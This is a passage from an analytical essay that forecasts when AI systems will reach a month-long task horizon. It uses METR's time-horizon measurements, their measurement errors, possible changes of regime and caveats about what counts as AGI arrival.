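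The paper's two-part model has fared better, but it hasn't been tested. It puts the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, after METR's measurements had stopped being reliable. An objection in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies to both versions. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster should therefore put some weight on a plateau, but very little on any estimate of where it is.

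### A possible further break

METR has also looked for a more recent change, in a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

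This finding is based on Epoch AI's index, and applying it to time horizons is a large assumption. If it holds, the 89 days become about 45, and a forecaster starting from Opus 4.6 would have expected the month-long horizon in July 2026, with an interval from late May to late October. All of these dates had passed by November 2026, but METR's tasks were too short to show whether a model had reached that horizon.

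The evidence for this break also depends on which models are included. As thezvi concedes, public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The case for a faster slope rests on Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Epoch AI faced the same problem of telling a jump from a new slope, but here there has been less time to observe what follows.

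### How earlier extrapolations did

Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the record-setting models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times as long.

Cotra (2026) describes a similar miss of her own in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within a month.

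Her 24-hour forecast is implicitly weighted across regimes. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the tasks in use when she wrote, and that rate would have given about 62 hours by December. On a log scale, 24 is about a sixth of the way from 20 to 62, so she in effect gave the fast regime about a sixth of the weight.

These misses are all in the same direction, which is some reason to favour the shorter windows. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two checks overlap in time and both cover a period that people now single out for its fast progress. A similar check made just before a slowdown would have favoured the long window.

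### Errors in the measurement

The horizon is an estimate, and errors in it carry over to the arrival date. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its model that had inflated the horizons of recent systems more than those of older ones. METR reports that the fix lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the three doubling times above predate it.

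The effect on the rate is small. At 89 days per doubling, the period from January 2024 to November 2025 contains nearly eight doublings, and a 20% fall would take about a third of a doubling off the end. The doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days, which adds two weeks to the wait for a month-long horizon.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. In January METR replaced part of its task suite, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The older GPT-4 models scored lower on the new suite, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher. With the old tasks, the same formula gives a date four months later for a month-long horizon.

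The starting value is the least certain number. Cotra quotes a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, almost as many as the 3.8 between the model and the threshold. METR also analysed the same runs in other reasonable ways, and the table shows how some of these change the forecast if the doubling time stays the same.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Hours | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 131 days | Wait at 196 days |
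|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12.0 | 340 days | 500 days | 750 days |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 | 400 days | 600 days | 890 days |
| Unpublished tasks, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 5.3 | 440 days | 650 days | 970 days |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 66 | 120 days | 180 days | 260 days |

The second row excludes tasks whose text is public, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the difference mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The third row adjusts for error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. About four in five of METR's expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be overestimated, which pushes up the horizons of the strongest systems. METR has little confidence in the size of that adjustment.

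Improving a model's record can also shorten its estimated horizon. When METR altered the record of Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

### Whether a flat stretch of difficulty could mimic a break

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of time outside that range. Their models predicted held-out results better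 than a linear version on all twelve of their measures, and most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

A tenfold gain from 3 to 30 minutes is then much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on METR's chart. Models were passing through the flat band during 2024, when the two-slope fits place the bend. Nguyen and Fithian do not ask whether the band could create a false bend, so what follows is an inference from their results.

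Suppose ability improves at a constant rate that normally doubles the horizon every six months, and a doubling inside the band needs only a fifth of the usual gain. The horizon would cross the band's 3.9 doublings in under five months instead of nearly two years, then go back to doubling every six months. Anyone fitting two slopes soon after the crossing would find a break in the horizon trend, even though ability had improved at a constant rate throughout.

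Two facts count against this explanation of METR's bend. First, the illusion produces a jump that soon ends, but METR's series kept its pace after leaving the band. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of about 113 days, all of it above 30 minutes. Second, METR's straight-line method largely hides the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to time, and after rescaling the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the bend appears in ability too. The flat band would be more likely to mislead someone who used Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons, which do speed up inside it.

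Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the longest current tasks. A second flat stretch at, say, 50 to 200 hours, or a steep one, would look like a change of regime. The flat stretch would bring the month-long horizon much sooner, and the steep one would delay it.

### The end of the measuring range

None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from humans who finished them. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Malo and colleagues note that the largest estimate METR has published is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026.

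Between Opus 4.6 and late November 2026, the three doubling times would have taken the horizon to about 113, 55 or 33 hours. METR's tasks can't distinguish between these predictions because all three are beyond the reliable range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The series has therefore stopped providing evidence about which regime holds just when forecasts depend on it most. The Epoch index still covers new models, but it has no unit like hours, so it can't be used to determine when a system reaches a horizon of one working month.

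### What counts as arrival

A 50% horizon of one working month does not amount to AGI by Davidson's definition. METR notes that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can usually score them, whereas much real work has vague goals and involves other people. It also notes that its human times are for people with little background on the task, such as a new hire, and that an experienced professional with the relevant context would often be faster. METR's horizon also leaves out cost, while Davidson's definition requires AGI to be no more expensive than the human.

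Each of these can move the threshold by several doublings. Reliability is the easiest to quantify. The model with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a gap of 2.5 doublings. Malo and colleagues estimate that the 80% horizon will reach a working month in September 2028 using the fit since 2023, and in August 2030 using the fit since 2019. These dates are one year and nearly two years later, respectively, than their estimates for the 50% horizon.

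METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. AGI must master every domain, so it arrives only when the last one reaches the required horizon. If that domain's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's but grows equally fast, it reaches any given length 6.6 doublings later. This adds 590 days at the fastest of the three rates and about 1,300 at the slowest.

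The assumption of equal speed may be too optimistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks and that horizons on it are much shorter. He also reports that between June and October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. If he is right, the two series differ in slope as well as height, and no fixed number of extra doublings can convert one into the other. However, this growth record covers only four months at one company.

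Reaching a higher threshold also requires the fast regime to last longer. Suppose it began in January 2024 and had survived two years by February 2026. Under the uniform prior used earlier for staying probabilities, it has a 76% chance of lasting until progress at the 89-day rate reaches the month-long horizon, and a 53% chance of lasting until a horizon of ten working years. If it ended halfway to the month-long horizon and progress fell back to the 196-day rate, the crossing would move from January to the end of July 2027. The same slowdown halfway to ten working years would delay that crossing by about a year and a half.
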